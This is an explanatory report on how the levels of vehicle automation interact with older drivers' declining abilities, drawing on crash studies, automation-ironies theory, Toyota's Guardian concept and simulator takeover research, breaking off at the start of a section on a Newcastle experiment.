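# Raising vehicle automation as driving skill declines, and the people who supervise automated vehicles

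## What each level of automation still asks of a person, and how driving ability declines

Driving automation transfers some or all of the work of driving from a person to equipment in the vehicle. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, sorts it into six levels, numbered 0 to 5, in a document called J3016. A person still does or oversees the driving at the lower levels, but a vehicle at the top level needs no driver. Because driving ability tends to fall in old age, the scale can look like a plan in which the car takes over one more step each time its driver loses an ability. Driverless vehicles have also created paid work for people who supervise them, often from a distance.

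A 78-year-old woman who has driven for more than fifty years may find that oncoming headlights dazzle her for longer than they used to, and that she needs more time to be sure a busy junction is clear. She might buy a car that steers and keeps its distance on the motorway while she watches. The car helps her if it takes over what she now does badly and leaves her what she still does well, but it may harm her if it does the reverse.

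### What remains for the person at each level

The driving task consists of the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, and watching for and responding to events. It does not include choosing the destination or route. At Level 0, the person does the whole task. The car may sound a warning or brake hard in an emergency, but J3016 does not count such brief interventions as automation because the person is driving before, during and after them. A Level 1 system takes over either steering or speed for long stretches, but never both at once.

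At Level 2, or partial automation, the car both steers and controls speed, while the driver watches the road all the time and remains responsible for the driving. Carmakers also use the labels "Level 2+" and "Level 2++", which J3016 does not contain, for systems that handle more situations or let the driver take their hands off the wheel. BMWBlog's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that the person using these systems is still legally the driver and must monitor traffic throughout. Tesla's December 2026 notice to its Chinese customers is stricter. Global Times' *Tesla to roll out driver-assistance features in China* reports that it tells drivers to remain alert, keep both hands on the wheel and be ready to intervene at any time.

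At Level 3, or conditional automation, the car does all the driving under set conditions and the driver may look away, but she must resume driving when the car issues a takeover request. According to *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), she then has to rebuild her picture of the traffic, understand what the request means and physically get back to the controls. UN Regulation 157, the international rule for Level 3 systems, ordinarily gives her at least ten seconds before the car starts to stop by itself.

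Level 4, or high automation, removes the duty to take over. The car does all the driving within set operating conditions and, when something fails, brings itself to a stable stop, called a minimal risk condition. *Automated and Autonomous Driving* (2025), from the German inspection company TÜV SÜD, gives urban traffic in central Europe, with its particular climate, roads and surroundings, as an example of such conditions. A Level 5 car would do the same on any road that a person could drive, but nobody sells one.

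| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches | Who takes over | Skill the person must retain | System on sale or in service, late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Person | Person | Nobody; the person is already driving | All of driving | Ordinary car with automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Person and car, one function each | Person | Person, at once | All of driving | Adaptive cruise control, used alone |
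| 2 | Car | Person, all the time | Person, at once, often without a warning | Long attention without action; spotting what the system missed; all of driving | BMW Highway Assistant |
| 3 | Car, under set conditions | Car, under set conditions | Person, after a takeover request | Noticing the request; grasping the scene quickly; all of driving | Changan and BAIC pilot cars in China |
| 4 | Car, within its limits | Car, within its limits | Nobody; the car stops safely by itself | None inside the limits; all of driving outside them, if the car has a steering wheel | Waymo robotaxis |
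| 5 | Car, everywhere | Car, everywhere | Nobody | None | None |

The skill column lists "All of driving" in every row up to Level 3, because the system may hand back the car in a situation that requires the skill of an ordinary competent driver. Levels 2 and 3 also add demands that ordinary driving lacks. Azimi and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, report that long passive monitoring lowers vigilance and slows the driver's response when the automation fails. For the woman of 78, the large drop in what she must be able to do therefore comes between Level 3 and Level 4, and whether she can move to Level 4 depends on what is available for her to buy.

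### What a driver could buy at the end of 2026

Level 3 automation has suffered a setback at Mercedes-Benz, which in December 2021 became the first carmaker to meet the international requirements for it. The company offered its Drive Pilot system in Germany from May 2022. According to *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*, on the Czech motoring site Auto.cz, the German version worked up to 60 km/h in dense traffic and later up to 95 km/h. The American version worked only on approved motorways, in daylight and good weather, at speeds below 40 mph. Mercedes left the system out of the updated S-Class and EQS of 2026, citing weak demand and high production costs. Its technical chief, Jörg Burzer, has since conceded that the company launched the technology too early.

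A second Auto.cz article, *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3*, reports that BMW followed with Personal Pilot L3, which it sold from 2024 to the middle of 2026. The system worked only on approved stretches of German motorway, in slow traffic, at up to 60 km/h. It cost about €6,000. BMW's Level 2 Highway Assistant lets drivers keep their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, and according to BMW's development chief, Joachim Post, buyers who compared the two found it easy to choose Highway Assistant. They gave up the right to look away but could use the system on most of a motorway journey.

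Neither company has abandoned Level 3 for good. HT Auto's *Mercedes-Benz backs away from Level 3 autonomy, focuses on Level 2++ tech* reports that Mercedes plans to skip Level 3 and go on to Level 4. But according to a more detailed account in Auto.cz, Mercedes is working on a Level 3 version for speeds up to 130 km/h, with no launch date, and its head of assistance systems said in June that the company was not giving up Level 3. In the United States, Ford plans a Level 3 system for 2028, according to TimesLIVE's *Ford to offer its first hands-off driver-assistance system in 2028* (2026). General Motors will start with the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, as Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*. The Escalade IQ is an electric SUV priced above $125,000, so few older drivers will first use the system in that car.

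China is moving in the opposite direction, though slowly. Its industry ministry granted the first conditional approvals for Level 3 cars in December 2025. According to UA.News' *Volkswagen receives China permit to test Level 3 system*, a Changan saloon may use the system up to 50 km/h on designated expressways in Chongqing, and a BAIC Arcfox up to 80 km/h on three routes in Beijing. UA.News describes these as approvals for sale, but private buyers may still be unable to get either car. Sina Auto's *工信部公布首批L3级自动驾驶车型准入许可，两款车暂不面向个人销售* (2026) says that designated companies operate both and the public can only hail a ride. That page is an automatic summary of search results, which makes it weak evidence by itself, but it fits the official language. In October 2026 a ministry official quoted in Lianhe Zaobao's *中国工信部司长：自动驾驶即将进入商业化推广阶段* (2026) still spoke of pilots and of a second batch under way.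 Volkswagen has a permit to test in Hefei and aims to deliver its first Level 3 functions in China in the second half of 2027, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026).

Level 2 is the level of automation that carmakers sell in quantity, and it has spread from motorways into towns. Mercedes' new system, MB.Drive Assist Pro, uses 27 sensors and helps with lane changes, junctions, turns and traffic lights. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports an early-access programme in selected Californian cities from December 2026, and Auto.cz expects German orders in the first half of 2027. By Tesla's count, its comparable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), has about 1.7 million paying users (Teslarati, *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for*, 2026), all of whom must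 watch the road.

In early December 2026, unsupervised driving in a privately owned car was still a promise, or at most a matter of first deliveries. Teslarati's *Tesla Assisted Driving gets partial approval in China, but it's still hands-on* (2026) reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told shareholders on 3 December that the company was "very close" to letting owners fall asleep on the way. In July 2025 he had promised unsupervised personal use in some areas by the end of that year. Tesla's target is now the second quarter of 2027, and Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027* describes a narrower promise, in which owners will place their cars in Tesla's Robotaxi network and the cars will drive unsupervised only in the districts that service covers.

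The Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, could reach private owners sooner. Tesla invited "select customers" to order it in November at an estimated $29,990 plus $299 a month, with delivery estimated for December. According to Mint's *Tesla opens sales of autonomous Cybercab for ‘select’ customers*, the car will work only in supported service areas, and the US road safety regulator is investigating whether a vehicle without manual controls meets federal standards. A smaller company, Tensor, has promised to deliver a Level 4 car to private owners in 2026. Owners will also be able to drive it themselves, according to Darth Sahara (2026) in *Tensor показала личный автомобиль с автопилотом четвёртого уровня*. Mercedes does not expect Level 4 in its production cars until after 2030. German approval rules are another obstacle because they focus on public transport and logistics,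 and TÜV SÜD considers some of their requirements hardly feasible for private customers.

Level 4 is available as a service. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, runs commercial robotaxis in 11 US cities, according to Mint's *Tesla's $29,990 Cybercab orders open for select buyers*. If the 78-year-old woman lives in one of those cities, she can already travel by car without driving. Otherwise, her realistic choice in late 2026 is between an ordinary car with emergency braking and a Level 2 car that she must supervise.

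### Decline through age and decline through disuse

Age-related decline is the loss of sight, attention, processing speed, strength or memory that comes with age or illness. It affects the woman of 78 whether or not she uses an automated system. Skill loss through disuse is the loss of a learned ability because automation has removed the practice. It can also affect a driver of 35. Practice may restore a lost skill, but it cannot clear a cataract. The woman of 78 can have both problems, because automation she buys to offset ageing also takes away some of the driving that kept her in practice.

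Ageing affects some driving abilities more than others. Steering within a lane, holding a speed and knowing the rules are habits built over decades, and healthy drivers keep them well. Older eyes admit less light and recover more slowly from glare. A stiff neck makes it harder to look over the shoulder or along a side road, and weaker legs can delay hard braking. The changes with the strongest measured link to crashes are in processing speed and attention, which determine how quickly a person takes in a scene and how well they can attend to its centre and edges at once.

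Researchers measure this with a test of the "useful field of view". A display appears on a screen for a fraction of a second, and the person has to identify an object in the middle while locating another towards the edge, sometimes among distracting shapes. Owsley, Ball and colleagues gave the test to 294 drivers aged 55 to 87 in Alabama and followed their crash records for three years (*Visual processing impairment and risk of motor vehicle crash among older adults*, 1998). Drivers who had lost 40 per cent or more of the useful field were 2.2 times as likely to crash as the others, after adjustment for age, health, mental status and days driven per week, though the confidence interval is wide, from 1.2 to 4.1. Most of the link came from difficulty in dividing attention when the display was very brief. Sharpness of sight, which the licensing office's letter chart measures, predicted crashes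 poorly.

Sight still matters for driving, and some vision loss is reversible. In a later study, *Impact of cataract surgery on motor vehicle crash involvement by older adults* (2002), Owsley and colleagues followed drivers with cataracts and found that those who had surgery had about half the crash rate of those who did not. Patients chose whether to have surgery rather than being assigned at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. Even so, eye surgery may help the 78-year-old woman more than a more expensive car would.

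Age alone is a poor guide to a driver's ability. People's response speeds vary more at 80 than at 30, partly because only some people develop dementia or glaucoma or have a stroke, and some 80-year-old drivers respond faster than the average 60-year-old driver. A rule that set the level of automation by age would therefore give many people help they do not need and miss younger drivers who do need it. Azimi and colleagues' survey of takeover research lists age among the factors that affect a takeover, but the better predictors it cites describe the driver's state at the time, such as gaze and heart rate.

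### Where older drivers crash

Older drivers have relatively few crashes involving speeding, alcohol or loss of control at night. They crash more at junctions, especially when they turn across oncoming traffic or pull out from a side road without priority. Preusser and colleagues (1998), in *Fatal crash risk for older drivers at intersections*, compared them with American drivers in their forties. Drivers aged 65 to 69 had 2.3 times the risk of a fatal collision with another vehicle at a junction, and 1.3 times the risk of a fatal crash in all other situations. For drivers aged 85 and over, the figures were 10.6 and 3.7. The junction figures probably exaggerate the difference in driving because the study counted only fatal crashes, and a car that pulls out is hit in the side, where it gives a fragile driver the least protection.

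Junctions combine several tasks that become harder with age. The driver must look in several directions, judge the speed of an approaching car, decide whether the gap is long enough and then move without delay. In *Factors leading to older drivers' intersection crashes*, Braitman and colleagues (2007) interviewed drivers who had been at fault in such crashes and found that those in their seventies had often seen the other vehicle but misjudged whether there was time to go, while those aged 80 and over had more often failed to see it.

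The BMW Highway Assistant that the dealer offers works on roads with physically separated directions of travel, where nobody turns across oncoming traffic. It takes over steering and speed control, tasks the 78-year-old woman does well, on the roads where drivers her age have the least trouble. The newer town systems do cover junctions, but at Level 2 she must still watch for cars the system misses, which requires the divided attention and quick judgement she is losing. Level 0 emergency braking requires nothing of her and leaves her to do the driving, which keeps her in practice, but it acts only in the last moment before a collision.

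### Correcting the death rate for frailty and low mileage

Deaths per kilometre driven rise steeply after about 75, and news reports often take the rise as proof that old people drive dangerously. The rate is the product of two others:

deaths per kilometre = crashes per kilometre × deaths per crash

Older drivers' death rate per kilometre depends on both how often they crash and how likely a crash is to kill them. If, to use invented figures, an older group crashes 1.5 times as often per kilometre as a middle-aged group, and each crash is three times as likely to kill the driver, the older group's death rate is 4.5 times as high. Li, Braver and Chen (2003) separated the two factors in US data in *Fragility versus excessive crash involvement as determinants of high death rates per vehicle-mile of travel among older drivers*. Frailty explained about 60 to 95 per cent of the excess deaths,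 depending on age and sex. Crash rates were markedly higher only from age 75, and this explained no more than 30 to 45 per cent of the excess deaths from that age on.

Crash rates per kilometre make older drivers look less safe than they are, because older people drive little. At every age, people who drive little have more crashes per kilometre, since they drive mostly on local streets full of junctions, while high-mileage drivers cover much of their distance on motorways. *Older drivers do not have a high crash risk* (Langford, Methorst and Hakamies-Blomqvist, 2006) compared drivers who covered similar distances each year, using a Dutch survey of more than 47,000 people. In that comparison, most drivers aged 75 and over were at least as safe as younger ones. Only those who drove less than 3,000 km a year, just over a tenth of the older group, had a raised crash rate.

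That correction may go too far. The survey relied on people's own estimates of their mileage, and Staplin, Gish and Joyce (2008), in *"Low mileage bias" and related policy implications*, showed that low-mileage drivers tend to underestimate their distance, which inflates their crash rate per kilometre. Declining ability may also cause low mileage, because people who feel their driving getting worse drive less. The old figures also overstate present risk. Cox and Cicchino (2021), in *Continued trends in older driver crash involvement rates in the United States*, found that fatal crash involvement per licensed driver fell by 43 per cent between 1997 and 2018 among drivers aged 70 and over, about twice the fall among middle-aged drivers.

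After these corrections, crashes still increase late in life, but by much less than the death rate implies, and the increase varies from person to person. Because older people are frailer, a system that only lowers the speed of impact may save the life of a 78-year-old woman in a crash that a 40-year-old driver would have survived without it.

### The people who supervise automated vehicles

Once the car needs no driver, the human work moves to paid staff. A safety operator, for example, sits in a test or early-service vehicle, watches the system and can take control. Jalopnik's *GM Is Testing Eyes-Free Driving In Michigan And California* (2026) reports that General Motors began testing its eyes-off system on American highways in March 2026 with 200 cars, each with a safety operator.

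A remote assistant gives information or advice to a driverless car, which continues to drive itself. The advice can be wrong. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the NTSB, the US accident investigation board, describes a case from January 2026. A Waymo car in Texas sent a query about whether it faced a school bus with active signals, an assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

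A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates a car from a distance, and so needs ordinary driving skill and a fast, reliable data connection. Germany has had a separate regulation for remote driving since 2025.

German law requires a driverless vehicle to have a technical supervisor, a natural person who can switch off the driving function and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor does not steer and does not have to watch any one vehicle continuously.

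A field technician travels to a stopped vehicle to do work that can't be done remotely, such as cleaning a sensor or changing a tyre. The technician may also have to drive the car away manually, so even a driverless service has to employ people who can drive.

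## Theory: why more automation does not always need less skill

It seems obvious that the more of the driving a car does, the less its driver needs to be good at. Engineers expected much the same when they automated chemical plants and aircraft, and Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why they could be disappointed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued roughly as follows:

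1. Designers automate the work they know how to automate, which is mostly the routine part.
2. The person gets what is left, namely watching the machine and taking over when it cannot cope.
3. Taking over needs more skill than usual, because by then something has probably gone wrong.
4. People keep a skill, and an up-to-date picture of what is happening, by doing the work.
5. The machine now does the work.

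If the person remains the fallback, better automation can leave her with harder tasks and less preparation for them. Bainbridge thought the most successful systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely use the controls.

Her evidence for the fourth premise came from process plants. An experienced operator who moves a process to a new setting makes few adjustments, and the output settles quickly. A novice overshoots, then overcorrects. Unused physical skills decay, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when, so an operator who has spent years watching may be a novice again when the alarm sounds. He also lacks a feel for the state of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in fifteen to thirty minutes early to get it, whereas a driver who has to take over from a car has only seconds.

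Watching an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happened. She adds that a company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check it. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. A driver, for example, can see that the car is in the middle of the lane but not whether its camera has registered the cyclist ahead.

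The argument applies less well to cars than to power stations. A plant operator may only monitor for years, whereas a motorist who uses automation on the motorway still drives herself to the slip road and through the town at the other end. Some handovers are also undemanding, such as one at the end of an approved stretch of road in light traffic. The fifth premise is therefore only partly true of today's drivers, and how much skill they lose has to be measured. The premise may become truer. Bainbridge reports a worry that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. A woman of 78 who has fifty years of ordinary driving experience is like the earlier operators, whereas someone who gets a licence this year and uses Level 2 from the start may reach 78 with much less skill to fall back on.

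### Which part of the work the machine does

Two systems can both help a driver a great deal but leave her with very different work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, provide a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It has four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A night-vision camera that picks out a pedestrian gathers information. A display that works out how soon an approaching car will arrive analyses it. An instruction to wait is a decision, and automatic braking is an action. The machine's share of the work can also vary within each stage. At the decision stage, for example, it might offer the driver a choice, go ahead unless she objects, or decide without her input.

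In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues used this scheme to combine 18 experiments, each of which had compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a later stage, or a larger share within a stage, as more automation. For each experiment they ranked the designs from least to most automated, ranked the results, and computed Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. In its simplest form:

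tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

A tau of +1 means that more automation always went with a better result, −1 that it always went with a worse one, and 0 that there was no overall relation. The average tau for performance was +0.51 over 16 experiments while the automation worked, but −0.34 over nine experiments when it failed and people had to do the job by hand. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. Situation awareness, a person's grasp of what the system and its surroundings are doing, also tended to fall as automation rose (−0.29), though two of the eleven experiments that measured it found the opposite.

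The authors also looked separately at six experiments in which the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. The trade-off was much steeper, with an average of +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. They concluded that where manual recovery matters, people should keep some part in deciding and acting. However, judging by the results listed for each experiment, only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 appears to be an average of two numbers and is weaker evidence than it looks.

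Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, so they leave open whether experienced people react in the same way. A later experiment suggests that they may not. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2019) tested expert operators in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant, varying how much a computerised system helped them through their procedures. They found no support for the trade-off, and on their measure situation awareness improved with more automation. In an exchange with the researcher D. B. Kaber, they also agreed with him that models built on stages of human thinking may not describe what operators do in complex systems.

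The 2014 team, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, replied the following year in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They pointed out that a valve in the plant had failed while the support system went on working. The experiment had no measure of routine performance and only eight crews in each condition. The operators' own ratings did fit the predicted trade-off. The team conceded that the 2014 analysis lacked real operators in complex settings, and that nobody yet knew how far the effect applied there.

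The valve example also applies to driving. If a lorry brakes suddenly, more automation will probably help a driver with slow reactions when the car's system detects the lorry, but is likely to have left her less ready to respond when it doesn't. A 78-year-old driver, like the nuclear crews, has decades of experience, but unlike them she has had no recent training for failures. Neither set of experiments provides much direct evidence about her.

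Slides on a NASA training site suggest making the system transparent, as a partial remedy, so that people can follow what it is doing. In a car, that might mean a screen showing which vehicles the sensors have detected. But to read it, a person has to glance away from the road and quickly compare the screen with what is outside, and someone who processes information slowly would find both difficult.

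### One driver at five levels

Suppose the 78-year-old woman's only serious weakness is that she now needs an extra second to take in a crowded scene. She has trouble gathering and analysing information, but she still makes sensible decisions and steers well. The table shows how the four stages relate to the levels of automation.

| Level | Taking in the scene | Working out what it means | Deciding | Steering and braking |
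| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver | Driver | Driver, except for routine steering or speed | Shared between driver and car |
| 2 | Car, with the driver checking | Car, with the driver checking | Car, unless the driver overrules it | Car, until the driver steps in |
| 3 | Car; driver after a takeover request | Car; driver after a takeover request | Car; driver after a takeover request | Car; driver after a takeover request |
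| 4, inside its limits | Car | Car | Car | Car |

At Level 0 she does all the driving, but she has some control over the pace. She can leave a long gap to the car in front, shop at ten in the morning when the roads are quiet, and wait at a side road until she is certain. By using her judgement in this way, she gives herself the time she needs to process what is happening. This works least well at busy junctions, where other drivers set the pace.

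Level 1 changes little. With adaptive cruise control she can choose the longest following distance and let the car hold it, which spares her some attention. She has to notice if the car fails to slow for something, but she has to look at the road anyway because she is still steering.

At Level 2 the driver's work becomes checking. She must take in the scene, decide whether the car has understood it, and act if it hasn't. At 120 km/h the car travels 33 metres during each extra second she hesitates. When she drives herself, she can slow down as soon as a scene becomes confusing, but the automation may fail without any such warning. Bainbridge describes an experiment in which computer help made performance worse, because the operator still made the decisions himself and had to check the computer as well.

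The town systems change what happens when the driver hesitates. When she drives herself and is unsure whether a gap is long enough, she can keep the car still while she thinks. If a Level 2 car judges that the gap is long enough and starts to pull out, it will keep going unless she stops it, so she has to decide in time to brake. A driver with quick perception and poor judgement might do better with such a car, since she would spot danger promptly and the car would make the choices she tends to get wrong.

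Level 3 automation frees a driver with weak skills from having to keep her attention on the road. But when the car issues a takeover request, she suddenly has to rely on those skills, and she does not choose how long she has to respond. Ten seconds may be plenty in a slow queue on a dry afternoon, but it may not be enough at motorway speed with a lane closed ahead. One advantage of a Level 3 car over a Level 2 car is that it begins to stop by itself if she fails to respond.

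At Level 4, the demand disappears while the car is within its limits. Bainbridge had proposed the same solution for industrial plants, which would shut down automatically where doing so was simple and cheap. Unlike an aircraft in mid-air, a car can usually stop, although stopping in a live motorway lane has its own dangers. Outside the limits she may still have to drive, perhaps on the unmarked lanes around her village, with less recent practice than she had at Level 0. But she can start from a standstill when she feels ready, and Bainbridge concludes that people can be impressive problem-solvers without time pressure but do worse under it.

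This driver needs quick perception slightly less at Level 1, more at Level 2, in bursts at Level 3 and not at all at Level 4. Levels 2 and 3 may therefore suit her worse than Level 1 or Level 4. The 2014 meta-analysis found only that the failure penalty grew with automation, with no best or worst point along the way, so it does not show this pattern by itself. The pattern appears because she is no longer the fallback at Level 4, so the penalty no longer falls on her.

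Whether she would actually be in more danger is a further question, because better automation also fails less often. Roughly:

risk from taking over = number of times she must take over × chance that she fails each time

Suppose, using invented figures, that a basic system needs a driver to intervene 100 times a year and she fails one time in 1,000, or 0.1 times a year. A better system needs her only 10 times a year. If lack of practice and a late start raise her failure rate to one in 50, she fails 0.2 times a year, and the better system has doubled her risk. If her failure rate rises only to one in 200, she fails 0.05 times a year, and her risk has halved. Bainbridge's argument gives a reason to expect fewer interventions and a higher failure rate, but it doesn't establish which change is larger, and the answer may differ between two drivers of the same age.

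### The case for adding help gradually

Cars can also become more automated without moving to a higher SAE level. Drivers often lose abilities one at a time as they age, and carmakers can add features that compensate for each loss. A blind-spot sensor helps drivers with stiff necks, emergency braking helps those who are slow to brake, and lights that adapt to oncoming traffic help those who see badly at night. Drivers don't have to supervise any of these features, and if one fails, they are no worse off than in an older car, provided they have not come to depend on it. They also still drive every day, so they lose little practice.

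The theory supports this approach quite well. Much of the help is in the first two stages, gathering and analysing information, where this driver is weak and where the meta-analysis suggests that automation failures do less harm. Bainbridge treats computer support for an active operator as a serious alternative to replacing him. She cites simulator research in which people controlled one simple process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit, and takes this as a sign that help is best used when the workload is high. A car built on that principle would help most at a busy crossroads and least on an empty motorway. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response instead of a human one, and emergency braking is the equivalent in a car.

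Elderly drivers who reject partial automation and wait for Level 4, because a car that needs no driver is better in theory, may also end up with no car. Toyota (2020) points out that when elderly people lose their mobility, they lose independence and quality of life. Few of them live where a robotaxi runs, so partial automation may let a 78-year-old woman keep driving for another five years.

I find this case persuasive for single functions, though it has weak points. Each warning is one more thing to take in. Bainbridge noted that many flashing lights confuse operators, and that people react more slowly when they follow advice than when they work out what to do themselves. The driver with slow processing could have trouble with five different chimes. She may also start to leave shorter gaps because she trusts the brakes.

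Automation could also hide a driver's decline. Bainbridge warned that automatic control in an industrial plant can camouflage a developing fault by correcting for it until it no longer can. A lane-keeping system could do the same with a driver's errors. If it nudges her back into lane twice a month this year and twice a day next year, she and her daughter in the passenger seat may not notice the change. If the car counted its corrections and showed her the count, the same system would give her an early warning.

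### Backing up the driver and driving for her

Toyota calls the two ways of using the technology Chauffeur and Guardian. Chauffeur aims at a car that drives itself, either everywhere or within set operating conditions. Gill Pratt, who led the company's research institute, sees it as a way to give mobility to people who cannot drive because of age or infirmity. Guardian keeps a human at the wheel and, according to Pratt, helps when the driving task approaches or exceeds what the driver can manage.

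The control method comes from fighter jets. When a modern fighter pilot moves the stick, a computer translates the movement into commands thousands of times a second and keeps the aircraft within safe limits, called an envelope. In Toyota's version, "blended envelope control", the driver steers and the system changes the result only as far as it must to avoid a collision or a loss of control. This is harder in a car than in a jet, because the safe limits depend on the positions and likely movements of everything nearby as well as on the physics of the vehicle. Bainbridge recommended something similar in 1983, when she wrote that it is usually better to check the effects of a person's actions than to insist on a fixed sequence, since people reach the same result in different ways.

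At Level 2 the machine drives and the person watches for its mistakes, a task that people do badly according to vigilance research. Guardian reverses these roles, so the person drives and the machine watches for her mistakes. Boredom doesn't affect a computer's monitoring, and the driver stays in practice and aware of the traffic because she is driving. If the machine misses a danger, she is still alert and has her hands on the wheel. The two designs may share most of their sensors and software (Pratt says that Toyota uses the same underlying technology for both), so they differ mainly in who acts first.

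A Guardian is not necessarily easy to build. It has to detect a bad decision before it can correct it, and some of the errors that matter most in old age look normal until very late. For example, a car waiting at a side road looks normal until the driver pulls out into a gap that is too short. The system then has to predict the approaching car's path and block her command within a fraction of a second. If it blocks the command wrongly, it may stop her halfway across the road.

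Toyota illustrated the idea with a three-car crash on a Californian interstate, in which nobody was hurt. One of its test cars was there, driven by a person with the automation off. Toyota's engineers reconstructed the scene and concluded that a future Guardian could have avoided or softened the collision by accelerating away. This is the company's own judgement about a system that was not running. Older emergency systems rely on braking, and the example shows why a system like Guardian might need to do more than that.

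The two designs differ less when the driver stops driving altogether. MIT's *Driving a human-machine collaboration* describes a Guardian that monitors the driver's eyes with a camera and, if she falls asleep, takes control and stops the car safely. John Leonard, an MIT professor who worked on the project, also showed a version that drives for an inattentive person and later offers to give control back. That handover has the same difficulty as a Level 3 takeover, and the person receiving it has just been inattentive. A driver with worsening dementia may need this kind of rescue so often that the car is in effect her chauffeur. Toyota's white paper says that driving ability can change from moment to moment with fatigue, illness or age, which is a reason to want a backup that adapts. But a backup that can replace the driver for an hour needs almost everything that a Level 4 car needs.

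For the woman with slow processing and sound judgement, the two approaches suggest a different route from the one the SAE numbering implies. She would drive with increasing automated backup for as long as she drove better than the automation, then move to a car or service that needs no driver, and could skip Levels 2 and 3.

### Does it matter that motorways are already safe?

A sceptic may object that the argument over Level 2 hardly matters for older drivers, because carmakers first automated motorway driving, which gives older drivers relatively little trouble. Even a perfect system can remove only the risk on the roads where it is used. If motorway driving accounted for a tenth of a driver's risk of a serious crash (an invented figure), a system that halved the motorway risk would cut her total risk by 5 per cent.

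That is a strong objection to buying motorway automation as a remedy for ageing, but it has limits. Older people have few motorway crashes partly because many avoid motorways, so a low count does not prove a low risk per kilometre. The American figures on fatal junction crashes do not settle this either, because they count motorways together with many other situations.

A driver may also want the system for reasons other than avoiding crashes. It might let her visit a friend 200 kilometres away, or arrive less tired and so cope better with the town at the end. The evidence for the second benefit is unsettled. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some earlier studies found partial automation led to an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found that workload stayed close to that of manual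 driving. The longer trip may also end in an unfamiliar city full of the junctions she finds hardest, which could reduce her safety more than the system improved it on the motorway.

The same objection weakens one of the arguments against motorway automation. If she uses automation only on motorways, she mainly loses practice at staying in lane and keeping her distance from the car ahead, which she has done for fifty years. She still practises at junctions whenever she drives in town. Disuse becomes a larger worry once the system also handles the crossroads on her way to the shops.

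## Simulator experiments on older drivers taking back control

A Level 3 car lets the 78-year-old woman read on the motorway, as long as she can resume driving soon after a takeover request. Researchers have tested whether older people can take back control in this way, mostly in driving simulators. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021), in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, explain that simulators let researchers stage dangers they could not stage on a real road.

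Nearly all the experiments comparing older with younger drivers were published between 2016 and 2024. Two teams that published in 2025 studied mental ability instead, one in older people with mild cognitive impairment and the other in drivers aged 20 to 60.

### The standard experiment

The participant sits at a steering wheel and pedals in front of one or more screens, and practises until the controls feel familiar. The test then runs as follows:

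1. The simulated car drives itself, for as little as one minute or for more than half an hour.
2. The participant does something else, such as reading a text aloud. In a comparison run, or in a comparison group, participants watch the road.
3. Something blocks the lane ahead, usually a stationary vehicle, and the car issues a takeover request by voice, tone or written message.
4. The participant has to brake or change lanes before the time budget runs out.

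The time budget is the distance to the obstacle divided by the car's speed. At 60 mph a car covers 26.8 metres a second, so an obstacle 536 metres away gives the driver 20 seconds.

Researchers time several points in the driver's response. Reaction time usually ends when her eyes are on the road, her hands on the wheel and her feet on the pedals. Takeover time ends at her first deliberate input, which many teams define as turning the wheel by two degrees or moving a pedal by a tenth of its travel. Some also record when she switches on the indicator, as a sign that she has decided to change lanes. A driver can have a short takeover time without understanding the scene, because a small nervous tug at the wheel would count as an input.

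To judge the quality of a takeover, researchers often use time to collision, which is the distance left to the obstacle divided by the car's speed, both measured when the driver clears the lane. A low value means she moved over late or was driving fast. Researchers also measure how much she turned the wheel and how hard she braked, accelerated or swerved. Cao, Zhou and colleagues, in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, complain that findings are hard to combine because the field has no standard set of measures. A long time to collision can also be misleading because, according to a review of 100 articles by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, it often comes from abrupt braking.

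Several of these experiments report effect sizes as partial eta squared:

partial eta squared = variation due to the effect ÷ (variation due to the effect + unexplained variation)

By convention, 0.01 is a small effect, 0.06 a medium one and 0.14 a large one.

### Reading aloud in Newcastle

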